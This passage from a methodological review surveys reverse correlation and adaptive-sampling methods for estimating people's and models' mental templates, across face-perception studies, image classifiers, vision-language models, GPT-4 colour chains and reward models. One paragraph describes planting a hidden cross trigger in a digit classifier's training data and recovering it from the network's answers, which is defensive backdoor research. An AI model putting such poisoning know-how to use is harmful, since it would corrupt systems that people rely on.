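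The 55 per cent is weak evidence that the two methods agree, because a positive result from reverse correlation hardly helped to predict whether a direct question would find an effect. The questionnaires confirmed 73 of the 127 positive findings, or 57 per cent. They also found a significant effect in 12 of the 21 cases where the original study had found none, which is also 57 per cent. However, 21 cases is a small sample, and the two methods may have agreed on the direction of effects more often than they would by chance.

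If reverse correlation reveals beliefs that people hide, the methods should disagree most on sensitive topics. Axt and colleagues asked other participants how offensive it would be to admit to each belief, how easily they could picture the groups, and how surprising they found each result. The methods did disagree more often about beliefs that people would hesitate to admit, but this pattern was no longer significant once the analysis included how surprising the results were. Only surprise reliably predicted disagreement, and the least surprising results were the most likely to match. Sensitive findings also tended to be surprising, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

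The sharpest disagreement was over religion. In a 2018 study, judges rated a portrait of a religious believer as more trustworthy and less hostile than a portrait of an atheist. When Axt and colleagues asked people directly about the two groups, 10 of the 12 comparisons were reversed, as were 6 of 12 in a second sample. In a small follow-up survey, 76 per cent of respondents agreed that religious people may look kind, helpful or trustworthy without being so. The portraits may have captured how people expect believers to look, while the questions were about character, so the two could differ even if nobody hid their views.

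In Lei and Bodenhausen's study, portraits of the poor looked more Black than the others, although people in an earlier study by Cox and Devine did not generally mention being Black when they described the poor in words. Lei and Bodenhausen suggest that people may be reluctant to state the association, or may not realise that they make it. The difference may also come from the task, because skin tone is one of the few things a producer can vary with a biracial base face, so even a weak association may decide many choices.

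Producers can also choose images to make a good impression. Kunst and colleagues considered whether their participants had picked female faces to avoid seeming sexist. They thought this unlikely because openly sexist participants produced similar portraits, but nothing in the procedure prevented it.

Defenders of the method, including Schmitz and colleagues, reply that a direct question can suggest its own answer, while producers can use any criterion. Axt and colleagues also took their questionnaires' questions from published reverse correlation results, which gave the questionnaires an advantage. They recommend reverse correlation for groups that researchers know little about, and they do not treat 55 per cent as a general rate of agreement.

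This is a good argument for letting producers choose freely, but most studies lose some of that freedom when researchers choose which traits the judges will rate. Axt and colleagues suggest letting judges describe the portraits in their own words. They also recommend giving the same participants both the choosing task and the direct questions, to show whether the people who produce hostile portraits are the ones who deny hostility.

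### Checks for people and for models

Most of these artifacts have a counterpart when the observer is a model judging written requests.

| Artifact | Control | Possible form with a model |
|---|---|---|
| The base image makes portraits alike | Subtract it; try another base | All test requests share one topic, so templates seem to agree |
| The noise limits which features can appear | Repeat with different noise | The experimenter varies only wording, so intent cannot appear in the template |
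| Stretching exaggerates weak preferences | Use one scale for everyone | Equalising the lengths of templates makes a slight preference look firm |
| The comparison category shapes the result | Test each category separately | "Harmful or harmless?" and "harmful or merely rude?" produce different templates |
| An average matches nobody | Cluster individual results first | Averaging several models, or several prompts, blends different rules |
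| Darkness or blur affects trait ratings | Measure it, equalise it and collect new ratings | Longer or clumsier requests seem more harmful |
| Other images influence judges | Randomise the set; add random-choice portraits | A model rates a request differently depending on the others in its prompt |
| A generator makes any result realistic | Feed it random answers | A language model turns random weights into a fluent "typical harmful request" |
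| Producers manage impressions | Ask the same people directly | Safety training affects both the model's choices and its stated reasons |

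## Image classifiers: their templates and how far these match people's

Image classifiers are well suited to reverse correlation on machines because an experimenter can show a network and a person the same noisy pictures. A network can also classify a million small noise images in about two minutes.

### Digits from a million squares of noise

Borji and Lin trained a small convolutional network, which detects local patterns and combines them into larger ones, to recognise handwritten digits. It classified 99.2 per cent of new digits correctly. They then fed it a million squares of white noise, each 28 by 28 pixels, and averaged the squares it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits.

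They did the same with logistic regression, a simpler classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and picks the digit with the highest sum. It was 92.5 per cent accurate, but its averages did not look like digits.

Borji and Lin then used the averages as templates to classify real digits. They multiplied each pixel of a digit by the matching pixel of a template, added up the results, and chose the template with the largest total. For comparison, they also used two other sets of templates: the average of the real digits in each class and the logistic regression's learned weights. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

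| Templates | Real digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Averages of real digits | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression's own weights | 83.8% |

The templates that looked like digits did worst. This makes sense if the weights that best separate two digits fall on the few strokes that differ, as the bottom stroke separates an E from an F. Averaging also suits logistic regression, which is close to a linear observer, better than it suits the convolutional network, which combines pixels in more complicated ways. A single template evidently captures little of what lets that network reach 99.2 per cent.

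Small colour photographs gave a similar result. Borji and Lin replaced the white noise with noise built from striped patches, in combinations typical of real photographs. The resulting templates looked more like their categories but classified slightly fewer photographs correctly (21.7 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent for white noise). Resemblance to the category is therefore poor evidence that a template is accurate, and a template may be quite informative even if nobody can recognise it. A better test is whether the template predicts the observer's answers to new stimuli, including the observer's mistakes.

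Borji and Lin also used the method to look for a hidden trigger. They drew a small cross in the top-left corner of half of the zeros in the training set and relabelled those zeros as ones. The trained network still classified clean digits almost perfectly, but it classified zeros with a cross as ones. Its classification images had a strong spot where the cross had been. The method needs only the network's answers, yet the spot was more pronounced than in an analysis of the network's gradients, which requires access to its internal workings. However, the cross was always in the same corner, and a trigger that could appear anywhere would probably have blurred into the background.

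### The objection that noise is unfamiliar

Training a network on digits or photographs pushes it towards the right answers on real pictures but does little to determine its answers to images it wasn't trained on, such as noise. Two networks could give the same answers for every photograph but different answers for noise, so a template estimated from noise might not describe how a network classifies real pictures.

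Some of Borji and Lin's results support this objection. Their digit network classified most of the noise as an 8. They suggest this is because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits, but the network may classify anything unfamiliar as an 8. When they fed the averages back into the network, it classified every one correctly except the average for 8, which it classified as a 2.

The problem was worse with seven larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Borji and Lin gave each network a million images of striped noise. Depending on the network, between 539 and 999 categories received no images. Two networks put all million images in a single category, so the average for that category is the average of all the noise and reveals nothing about the category. The best network's templates classified 0.18 per cent of real photographs correctly,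 when guessing would get 0.1 per cent. Some of these failures may have occurred because the noise images were 32 pixels across, while the networks were trained on images 224 pixels across.

Newer networks can also respond to noise with patterns that are not in the noise. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn from unlabelled images and process each image as a grid of small patches. White noise has no spatial structure, but the strongest components of the networks' response to it formed coherent patterns across the patches, such as smooth waves. To find out how much of this was a reaction to the particular noise, they compared the responses to eight different noise images. A large share of the response was the same for all eight images in DINOv2 and DINOv3, but only a little was in the older DINO networks.

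The same components also affect how these networks process photographs. In one version of DINOv3, they made up 2 per cent of the dimensions but accounted for 65 per cent of the variance. When Lin and colleagues scaled them down, this network's features located an object in 58.7 per cent of the images in one set of photographs, up from 27.0 per cent. Lin and colleagues trace the pattern to a training task in which the network predicts the content of hidden patches, which may bias it towards structure even when there is none.

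Lin and colleagues call this pattern a template, but it is not a set of decision weights for any concept. A response that is the same for every noise image could explain why a network gives nearly all of them the same label, but not why it picks one over another. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) reports that the patterns of activity pure noise produces in a vision transformer can correspond to meaningful concepts. It extracted recurring features from the network's responses to noise, then looked for the photographs that activated each feature most. In the later layers, these photographs shared coherent, high-level content.

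There is also evidence against the objection. Borji and Lin's templates classified digits better than chance and revealed the hidden trigger, which would not have happened if responses to noise had nothing to do with responses to real digits. In another experiment, they ran about 10 million trials on networks that told two digits apart, such as 1 and 7. The template from pure noise looked like the one from images that were 30 per cent real digit, but fainter.

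One remedy is to add the noise to a real picture, which keeps the stimuli closer to the pictures the network was trained on. Another is to train the network on noisy pictures. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* reports that networks trained this way are good models of how people see difficult images. But the extra training produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who wants to study the original.

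### The same noisy faces for people and networks

In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) had people and networks classify noisy faces as male or female. They made the faces by adding noise to an image halfway between an average man and an average woman, using the striped noise with 4,092 features that is common in social psychology. Sixteen people each classified 1,000 faces, and a network called VGG-Face classified 20,000. VGG-Face was first trained to identify individuals, and Song and colleagues had retrained it to classify gender, which it did with 98.6 per cent accuracy.

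The two classification images correlated at 0.73. The agreement was mostly in broad features:

| Stripes across the image | Correlation between people and VGG-Face |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 0.11 |

Song and colleagues conclude that people and the network share a template for the broad features only, but some of the decline in agreement at finer scales is probably due to leftover noise. The finest stripes account for 3,072 of the 4,092 features and the broadest for only 12, so 16,000 human answers determine the broad part of the template far more accurately than the fine part. Even two identical templates would therefore seem to agree less at the finer scales.

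Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with AlexNet, a network first trained to categorise objects. After retraining, it classified gender with 89.3 per cent accuracy, but its classification image had a correlation of −0.04 with people's. AlexNet's design probably does not explain this mismatch, because a network with the same design as VGG-Face, but trained to categorise objects, also differed greatly from people. They therefore attribute VGG-Face's human-like template to its training in telling individuals apart.

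They also tested the templates on 26,902 photographs of faces, scoring each photograph by how well it matched the template. The average scores of male and female faces were 1.62 standard deviations apart with VGG-Face's template and 1.58 apart with people's. If the scores for each sex are bell-shaped and equally spread, either template would classify about 79 per cent of the faces correctly. A scrambled template gave a separation of 0.30, and AlexNet's gave −0.35, slightly in the wrong direction.

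This last result weakens Song and colleagues' conclusion that AlexNet uses completely different information from people. A template that points the wrong way cannot explain how AlexNet gets nine faces in ten right. The noisy faces may have been so unlike the pictures AlexNet was trained on that its answers no longer reflected how it classifies real faces, or its method may be too complicated for a single template to capture. The low correlation shows that AlexNet and people responded differently to these noisy faces, but not which features AlexNet uses to classify photographs.

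### Human templates in a network's features

Averaging pixels works for faces in a fixed position, but it blurs dogs and trees, which can appear anywhere and in many shapes. Features from the middle of a network depend less on position and respond to textures and parts of objects, such as fur or eyes.

Vondrick and colleagues estimated people's templates for everyday objects using network features and also an older, hand-designed set of features that describes the directions of edges. They ranked real photographs by how well they matched each template, and measured how reliably the right objects came first. With network features, the template for a bottle barely beat chance, partly because it favoured blue objects. With edge features, it reached an average precision of 15.9 per cent. For people in photographs, the network features did better, at 65.6 per cent compared with 45.5. The two feature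 spaces may capture different parts of the same mental picture, so a poor template does not show that people have a poor idea of a bottle.

Vondrick and colleagues also used the human templates to train classifiers. An ordinary linear classifier learns whatever weights best separate its training examples, but they also required the weights to point within 30 degrees of the human template. This helped when there were only a few positive examples, sometimes by as much as 10 percentage points, so people's templates can make up for at least a little of the missing data.

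Researchers have applied the same approach to classifiers of other data, including one that separates speech from music. *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* examined classifiers that distinguish voice recordings made before and after sleep deprivation. The researchers gave each classifier between 9,800 and 20,000 random sounds and subtracted the average of the sounds it labelled "before" from the average of those it labelled "after". They drew the sounds from a simplified feature space to make the search more efficient.

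### Hundreds of concepts from one experiment

All these studies estimate one template at a time, for a concept the experimenter chose. A team at Yale University found a way to estimate hundreds at once, and compared people's templates with those of the network that supplied the features.

The team started with a network that had learned to categorise photographs and to resist small changes designed to fool it. For each stimulus, they drew random values for 1,024 of the network's features, matching how often each value occurs in real photographs. They then adjusted a random image until those features took the drawn values. The result was a dreamlike mixture of textures and parts with no clear object.

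A hundred people each viewed 100 of these pictures, all different, for five seconds apiece. After each picture, they typed one to three things they had seen. They used 2,578 different words in total, most often "grass", "sky" and "tree".

The team converted each word into 300 numbers using a *word embedding*, a table in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar numbers. They averaged the numbers for the words given to each picture. They then reduced both the picture features and the word numbers to a smaller set of uncorrelated components. If each row of V describes one picture and the same row of S describes the words people gave it, the analysis is

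M = VᵀS

This extends the usual average by multiplying each pattern by every component of the answer's meaning, instead of by +1 or −1. To get the template for a word with components s, the team computed M × s and generated a picture with the resulting features. This works even for words nobody typed, because the embedding relates them to words people did type.

Fifty new people then looked at pictures for 350 concepts and chose between the right label and a random wrong one. They recognised 270 of the concepts significantly more often than chance. Average accuracy was 88 per cent for the 250 words that people had typed most often and 74 per cent for 100 others. Some pictures failed, such as those for "feet", where people chose the right label only 25 per cent of the time.

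Choosing between two labels is fairly easy, since a green texture is enough to tell grass from a dog. In a harder test, another 50 people looked at pictures for the 100 most common concepts and typed their own guesses. The most common guess was exactly right for 37 of the concepts, compared with about one expected from random matching.

The network that generated these pictures had learned from photographs, so it might have produced recognisable objects from any numbers. To check, the team shuffled the words among the stimuli and generated pictures in the same way. They mixed the real picture of each concept with three made after shuffling, and asked 25 people to label them all. For 35 of 45 concepts, people gave the correct label to the real picture more often than to any of the other three. Most of the results therefore can't be explained by the generator alone.

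The team also checked how much the results depended on the word embedding. They removed every answer that contained a concept's name and estimated its template from the other words. For the ten most common concepts, the new templates correlated with the originals at 0.63 to 0.92. Related words therefore provide much of the information in the templates, which also means that the templates are not independent. If the embedding places "forest" too close to "house", the template for a forest will include features of houses.

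The experiment used about 37 trials for each concept that people recognised, far fewer than the 20,000 needed to recover a single letter S from pixels. It needed fewer because the feature space was restricted and every answer contributed to many templates.

### What it means for two templates to be the same

The team then gave the network the same pictures and used its three most probable categories as its answers. They split the data into halves, estimated templates for 100 common concepts from each half, and correlated them. The templates from the two halves correlated at 0.85 for the network and 0.56 for people. The correlations between people's templates and the network's were 0.49 and 0.46. The difference between the within-group and between-group averages was highly significant, so the network's templates were not the same as people's.

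How different two observers appear depends on how they are compared. They can be equally accurate and use different features, which is why *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* compares rats with a network by their classification images as well as their accuracy. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* describes a stricter measure, *error consistency*, which is whether two observers make mistakes on the same images. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, instead correlate how strongly two observers' internal responses favour each answer, image by image. By this measure, networks were about as similar to one another as monkeys were, but networks and monkeys were less similar, especially the networks that classified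 photographs best.

For templates, a useful definition is that two observers have the same template if their true weights point in the same direction in a shared feature space. Because errors in the estimates lower the correlation between them, the comparison needs the usual correction for reliability:

corrected correlation = r(A, B) / √(r(A, A′) × r(B, B′))

Here r(A, B) is the correlation between the two observers' estimates, and r(A, A′) and r(B, B′) are their reliabilities. The Yale figures give 0.475 / √(0.85 × 0.56), or about 0.69. The study does not report this value, which is calculated here from its published correlations. It suggests leftover noise accounts for a good part of the gap between 0.475 and 1, but not all.

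The network may have been no more unusual than a typical person, even though it differed significantly from the group. In the same study, eight other people each judged 750 pictures. Templates from two halves of one person's data correlated at 0.22, and templates from different people at 0.11. Applying the same correction gives a correlation of about 0.5 between two people's true templates. If every pair of people is equally similar, one person would correlate with the average of a large group at √0.5, or about 0.71, which is close to the network's 0.69. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of pictures and from averaged correlations.

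The correction assumes that the errors in the estimates are independent, which is plausible here because the team always compared one half of the pictures with the other half. It also assumes that each observer's two halves measure the same template. If different people contributed to each half, real disagreement among them would count as noise, and the corrected correlation would be too high.

The correction also doesn't account for a difference in the task. People could type any word, but the network's answers were limited to the ImageNet categories, which include many breeds of dog but not sky or grass, so its template for "sky" had to come from related words. This may have made the network look less similar to people than it is.

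### Borrowing the stimuli from one side

Other aspects of the design may have made the network's template look more like people's. The pictures varied along the network's own features, so neither template could include anything that people use but the network does not represent. Suppose people give a weight of 0.6 to a feature the network represents and 0.8 to one it does not, while the network relies entirely on the first. The full templates then have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but an experiment that varies only the first feature would find perfect agreement.

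Features that vary together can also create false agreement, because their covariance distorts the averages, as *Structure from Noise* confirms. Suppose one observer uses only the first of two features and another uses only the second, so their templates don't overlap. If the features correlate at 0.5, the averages point along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Dividing by the reliabilities makes the false agreement worse, because the distortion appears in every half of the data. The Yale team removed the correlations before relating features to words, but then converted the templates back to the original features, which probably restored some of the distortion.

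An experimenter could repeat the comparison with features from a second network or features that people describe in their own words. Agreement that appears in only one feature space would be suspect.

### Why random stimuli can miss a difference

Even a well-chosen feature space may not separate two observers if the stimuli are random. Two linear observers whose templates have a correlation of c give different answers to a random stimulus with probability

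arccos(c) / π

For c = 0.96, the two observers would disagree on 9 per cent of trials, or about 27 in a session of 300. A person's inconsistent answers could easily hide a difference this small. The other 273 trials provide little evidence about which of the two a person resembles more.

Guo, Schütt and colleagues ran into this problem in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), when they compared people with six networks that had the same design but different training. Some networks had learned to identify faces, some to reconstruct pictures of faces, one to work out the shape, lighting and pose behind a picture, and one to categorise objects. The 864 participants saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged the pairs by how different the two faces looked. Guo and colleagues then checked how well each network predicted the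 order. They tested similarity judgements and didn't use reverse correlation, but the difficulty with random stimuli is the same.

When the faces were random computer-generated heads seen from the front, no network predicted people's judgements significantly better than any other. Guo and colleagues then designed faces on which the networks would disagree. For each network, they calculated

u = f(fit of a second copy − fit of the best rival), where f(x) = −e^(−10x)

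The second copy had the same training as the original but started from different random weights. Including it ensures that the predictions reflect the training rather than one copy's starting weights. The function f penalises stimuli heavily when a rival fits better than the copy, and adds little reward once the networks are well separated. The computer adjusted the faces step by step to raise the average of u over all six networks, with limits to keep the images looking like faces.

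With these faces, two networks trained on computer-generated heads, one to identify faces and the other to reconstruct them, did significantly worse than the other four. When the heads were turned to the side, the designed faces widened the gap between the best and worst networks trained on such heads from 0.07 to 0.31, in units based on the correlation with people's rankings.

Random stimuli did not always fail. With random lifelike faces, the network that had learned to identify people in real photographs predicted people's judgements better than the other five did. Which network did best depended on the kind of face, and none predicted the judgements as well as people's consistency would have allowed. A single set of stimuli, random or designed, may therefore be misleading about which model is most like people.

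Designed stimuli are useful for deciding between known candidates, but random ones remain better for estimating an unknown template.

### Models that take both pictures and text

A vision-language model can answer questions about a picture in words, so an experimenter can give it almost the same instructions as a person. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have estimated such a model's template by averaging random noise. The closest work uses the model's choices in a different way.

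Cherep, Maes and Singh (*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. They used an image generator with ten sliders, each changing one recognisable property of the picture. On each trial, they moved one slider to a random position and asked the model whether the old or new picture better fitted a concept such as "trustworthy". They kept the chosen picture, moved the next slider, and repeated this 2,000 times from each of ten starting points. The concepts covered faces, art, the uses of objects, and whether an image looks authentic.

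The method assumes that every picture z has a hidden score ℓ(z) for the concept, and that the model picks the new picture z′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z))))

If so, the pictures kept over many trials appear with frequencies proportional to e^ℓ(z). They are a sample of what the model classifies as examples of the concept, and they show how much those examples can vary. A classification image instead gives the weights the model uses to decide. Cherep and colleagues report familiar biases and unexpected ones that did not appear when they asked the models directly.

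The assumption about probability matters because if a model always picks the picture with the higher score, the trials move towards its highest-scoring picture and stay there. The result would then look like a narrow idea of trustworthiness, when it shows only that the model answers consistently. Cherep and colleagues chose the ten sliders by hand from 64 candidates, which limits what the method can reveal. The same procedure works with people, so their templates could be compared directly with the model's.

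Other researchers compare vision-language models with people without varying the features at random. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) asked people and two models to interpret inkblots and abstract art, and to predict how members of various social groups would interpret them. The models' stereotypes differed from people's in structure, content and strength. Inkblots are ambiguous, like noise, but responses to a small fixed set of them do not show which details prompted an answer.

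Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models to judge how similar pairs of natural objects were, and used the answers to arrange the objects in a space. Using a standard theory of categorisation, they predicted people's classifications more accurately from this space than from one based on people's own similarity judgements. This agreement is striking, but it concerns which objects seem alike. Two observers could arrange the objects identically and still weight the dimensions of that space differently when they judge a particular concept.

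## Language models: perturbing words and attributes instead of pixels

An experimenter can vary a picture at random by making each pixel slightly lighter or darker. Each change can be as small as the experimenter likes, has an exact opposite, and leaves the other pixels alone. Words have none of these properties. No word is halfway between "poison" and "parcel", and no word is the negative of "poison". Swapping one word for another also tends to change several features at once. If "medicine" replaces "poison" in a question about rats, the question becomes both less dangerous and less alarming, so the experimenter can't tell from the answer which change mattered. Replacing a word with one drawn at random from the dictionary would probably turn the sentence into nonsense.

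Misspellings could be mild noise for a person but strong noise for a model. People read past many typing errors without noticing them, whereas one wrong letter can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens for a model. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared several ways of damaging text and found that random letter substitutions changed the models' output most, while typical keyboard slips changed it less.

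### Substitutes for noise

One substitute is to add or remove words at random. An experimenter could write a request with 20 optional phrases, include each with probability one half, and regress the answers on which phrases were present. This finds phrases that make the observer more likely to answer "harmful". But because each phrase is either present or absent, a perfectly consistent model may seem to ignore features that affect its answers only weakly, as the moderator did when each feature could only be +1 or −1. An added phrase can also change what the request asks for.

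Experimenters can also vary the attributes of a described case, such as the likely injury, the number of people at risk and the stated purpose. They draw a value for each attribute and write a request to match. The attributes can then vary independently, and people and models can judge the same requests. The results are easy to interpret, but they cover only the attributes the experimenters chose. If a language model writes the requests, it may use more alarming words when the danger is high, which brings back the correlation that the design was meant to remove.

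An experimenter can add independent Gaussian noise to the numbers in a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. This noise meets the mathematical conditions for averaging, but the experimenter cannot show the same stimulus to a person. It is also unclear how much the noise changes the model's interpretation of the input. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that input tokens could be recovered well above chance from heavily perturbed internal features.

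Real changes of wording also affect embeddings quite differently from independent noise. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) describes an experiment with the names of the ImageNet categories and 400 caption templates, such as "an image of" in place of "a photo of a". Rephrasing tends to shift the embeddings of different captions in a consistent way, so the numbers in an embedding change together. With independent noise, most trials would test changes that no rewording produces.

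A model's vocabulary is finite, so an experimenter can try every word in it. This avoids sampling error from the choice of words, but testing words one at a time misses interactions between them.

### Letting each choice determine the next stimulus

Most random stimuli have little to do with the concept under study. *Adaptive sampling* avoids wasting trials on them by using each choice to decide what to show next. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), Sanborn and Griffiths adapted a technique that physicists and statisticians use to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. Normally a computer compares the current sample with a slightly altered one and uses a formula to decide which to keep, but Sanborn and Griffiths had a person make that choice.

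Suppose the concept is the colour of a strawberry. The experimenter starts with any colour x, makes a random change to get x′, and asks which of the two better matches a strawberry. The chosen colour becomes the starting point for the next trial. Let p(x) be the observer's distribution over examples, meaning how probable colour x is for a strawberry. The method assumes that the observer picks the new colour with probability

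A(x′; x) = p(x′) / (p(x′) + p(x))

This is the Barker acceptance rule, under which an observer who considers x′ three times as probable as x should pick x′ 75 per cent of the time. Setting ℓ = log p gives the rule that Cherep and colleagues assumed for vision-language models.

Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, explain why the chain of chosen colours settles on p. Let q be the chance that the experimenter proposes x′ when the current colour is x, and suppose that the reverse proposal is equally likely. Then

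p(x) × q × A(x′; x) = p(x′) × q × A(x; x′)

because both sides equal q × p(x) × p(x′) / (p(x) + p(x′)). Now imagine a huge number of chains running at once, with a share p(x) of them at each colour x. On every trial, as many chains move from x to x′ as move back, so the shares stay the same. If a chain can get from any colour to any other and does not move in a fixed cycle, it eventually visits colours in these proportions wherever it started. The experimenter discards the early trials and treats the rest as a sample from p.

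The assumption about choice probabilities is a strong one. An observer who wants to be right should always pick the more probable colour. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, therefore derive the rule differently. They suppose that the observer gives each stimulus a score ℓ, adds an independent random error, and picks the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the probability of picking x′ is

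1 / (1 + e^(−γ(ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x))))

where γ is larger when the errors are smaller. If ℓ is log p, the chain settles on a distribution proportional to p^γ. When γ = 1, it visits a colour that is three times as probable three times as often. When γ = 3, it visits that colour 27 times as often.

Harrison and colleagues also introduced a variant based on *Gibbs sampling*, which changes one feature at a time. The participant moves a slider that controls, for example, the lightness of a colour while its other features stay fixed. The chain settles on p if the participant chooses each position with its probability given the other features:

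P(choose i) = p(xₖ = i | the other features)

They tested this on eight words, including "strawberry" and "lavender". New participants thought colours from the slider chains matched the words better than those from the two-option chains. Averaging ten people's slider positions at each step improved the match further. Averaging reduces the random error, so it moves the samples closer to the peak, as a larger γ does.

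Texts can't be adjusted with sliders, but *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo with people* (Hsu, Martin and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to run a chain through a collection of existing items. A computer measures how similar the items are and links each one to the same number of neighbours, so that a step between two neighbours is equally likely in either direction. The next proposal is usually a neighbour of the current item and occasionally a random jump. A poor similarity measure slows the chain but doesn't change the distribution it converges to. Hsu and colleagues used the method to study which words liberals and conservatives associate with morality. An experimenter could use it with a collection of real requests to avoid artificial sentences.

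### An early test on GPT-4

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, put GPT-4 in the place of the participant. They studied the colours of six objects, writing each colour as three numbers for hue, saturation and lightness. They compared four methods:

- asking GPT-4 directly for the object's colour;
- showing it random colours, asking whether each matched, and keeping those with a "yes";
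- running a two-option chain based on the Barker rule;
- running a Gibbs chain, in which GPT-4 filled in one missing number at a time.

The "yes" or "no" method is closest to ordinary reverse correlation, because earlier answers don't affect the stimuli. Each of the three sampling methods ran four times for 500 steps, giving 2,000 samples per object. The human data came from Harrison and colleagues' averaged slider chains.

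Zhu and colleagues divided the colours into a grid of 18 × 10 × 10 cells and compared GPT-4 with people in two ways. The Hellinger distance measures how much the whole distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The distance between the modes, in brackets below, measures only how far apart the most common colours are, apparently in grid steps.

| Method | Chocolate | Lemon | Strawberry | Grass | Eggshell | Lavender |
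|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | .99 (9.2) | 1.00 (13.5) | .80 (5.1) | 1.00 (6.3) | .98 (3.7) | 1.00 (5.4) |
| Random colours | .96 (4.6) | .99 (5.0) | .93 (5.5) | .99 (5.9) | 1.00 (4.9) | .87 (3.8) |
| Two-option chain | .85 (4.0) | .95 (3.2) | .93 (4.7) | .98 (5.5) | .96 (5.7) | .81 (5.8) |
| Gibbs chain | .95 (7.7) | 1.00 (9.3) | .93 (9.1) | .99 (6.5) | .87 (3.6) | .97 (3.6) |

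For every object except strawberry, the two-option chain came closer to people's distribution than the direct question did. But all the Hellinger distances were between 0.80 and 1.00, so the distributions hardly overlapped. The modes were much closer. They were 3.2 to 5.8 steps apart with the two-option chain, on a grid where opposite corners are 21 steps apart and two random cells are about nine steps apart.

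A small gap between the centres of the two distributions can produce this split if both are narrow. For example, two round clouds of colours with a standard deviation of one step, centred four steps apart, have a Hellinger distance of 0.93. A difference in width can also produce the split. If GPT-4's cloud had the same centre as people's but was five times as wide in each dimension, the distance would be 0.87. The widths probably differ here, because averaging ten people's answers narrows the human distribution.

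Small samples also inflate the distance. Harrison and colleagues' chains gave 150 averaged colours per object, for a grid of 1,800 cells. If GPT-4 and people had exactly the same distribution, spread evenly over 300 cells, comparing 500 GPT-4 samples with 150 human ones would still give a distance of about 0.68. Comparing two halves of the human data would show how large this effect actually is.

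The tasks also differed, since people saw colours while GPT-4 read codes such as "[274, 81, 47]". Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what the codes mean rather than about strawberries. The results suggest that adaptive sampling gets closer to people's answers than a direct question does, but they do not show how similar GPT-4's idea of these colours was to people's. If the same split appeared for harm, the model and people might roughly agree on the most typical harmful request but disagree about how far the concept extends.

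### What the chain settles on when answers are inconsistent

Later work has examined whether a language model has a single distribution to recover. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) apply Gibbs sampling to lists of attributes, such as a cat's age, breed, coat and hours of sleep. At each step, they remove one attribute and have a language model fill it in again from the others.

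The model's answers may be inconsistent. For example, its guesses about the coat for each breed may imply different combinations than its guesses about the breed for each coat. The chain still settles on a single distribution as long as every value always has some chance of being chosen, but that distribution is a compromise between the conflicting guesses and can depend on the procedure. Updating the attributes in a fixed order may give a different result from updating them at random. Choi and colleagues shuffle the attributes in the prompt at every step because the order in which they are listed can affect the model's answer.

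The compromise can still be more accurate than the model's first answers. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled proposed answers to maths problems as true or false, 64 at a time. The labels from Gibbs sampling were right 88.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.2 per cent when the model labelled each answer once, in random order.

Models are also poor at choosing at random. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for random whole numbers from 0 to 99, some came up far too often. Gibbs sampling corrected much of this bias in the base model, but less of it in the version trained to follow instructions. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A Gibbs chain in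 which the model fills in a missing number may therefore partly measure how common each number is.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, estimate a model's preferences without using a chain. They read the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer and estimate a single underlying preference, or prior, common to all the prompts. In one experiment, they gave small models random strings of letters and asked how far each letter had been shifted along the alphabet to encode a message. There was no message, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible. In this case, their estimate is almost the same as averaging the models' log-odds for each shift. Each model had its own clear preferences.

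This is probably the closest text equivalent to asking people to find an S in white noise. However, Cheng and colleagues averaged the answers, not the stimuli, so the result shows which answers a model favours when it has no evidence, but not which letters prompted them. They also stress that the prior summarises the model's behaviour and is not an object stored inside it.

### Trying every word

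In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten *reward models*. Developers train these models on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use the models' scores to train chatbots. Christian and colleagues asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. Models built on Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens to score, and those built on Gemma had about 256,000.

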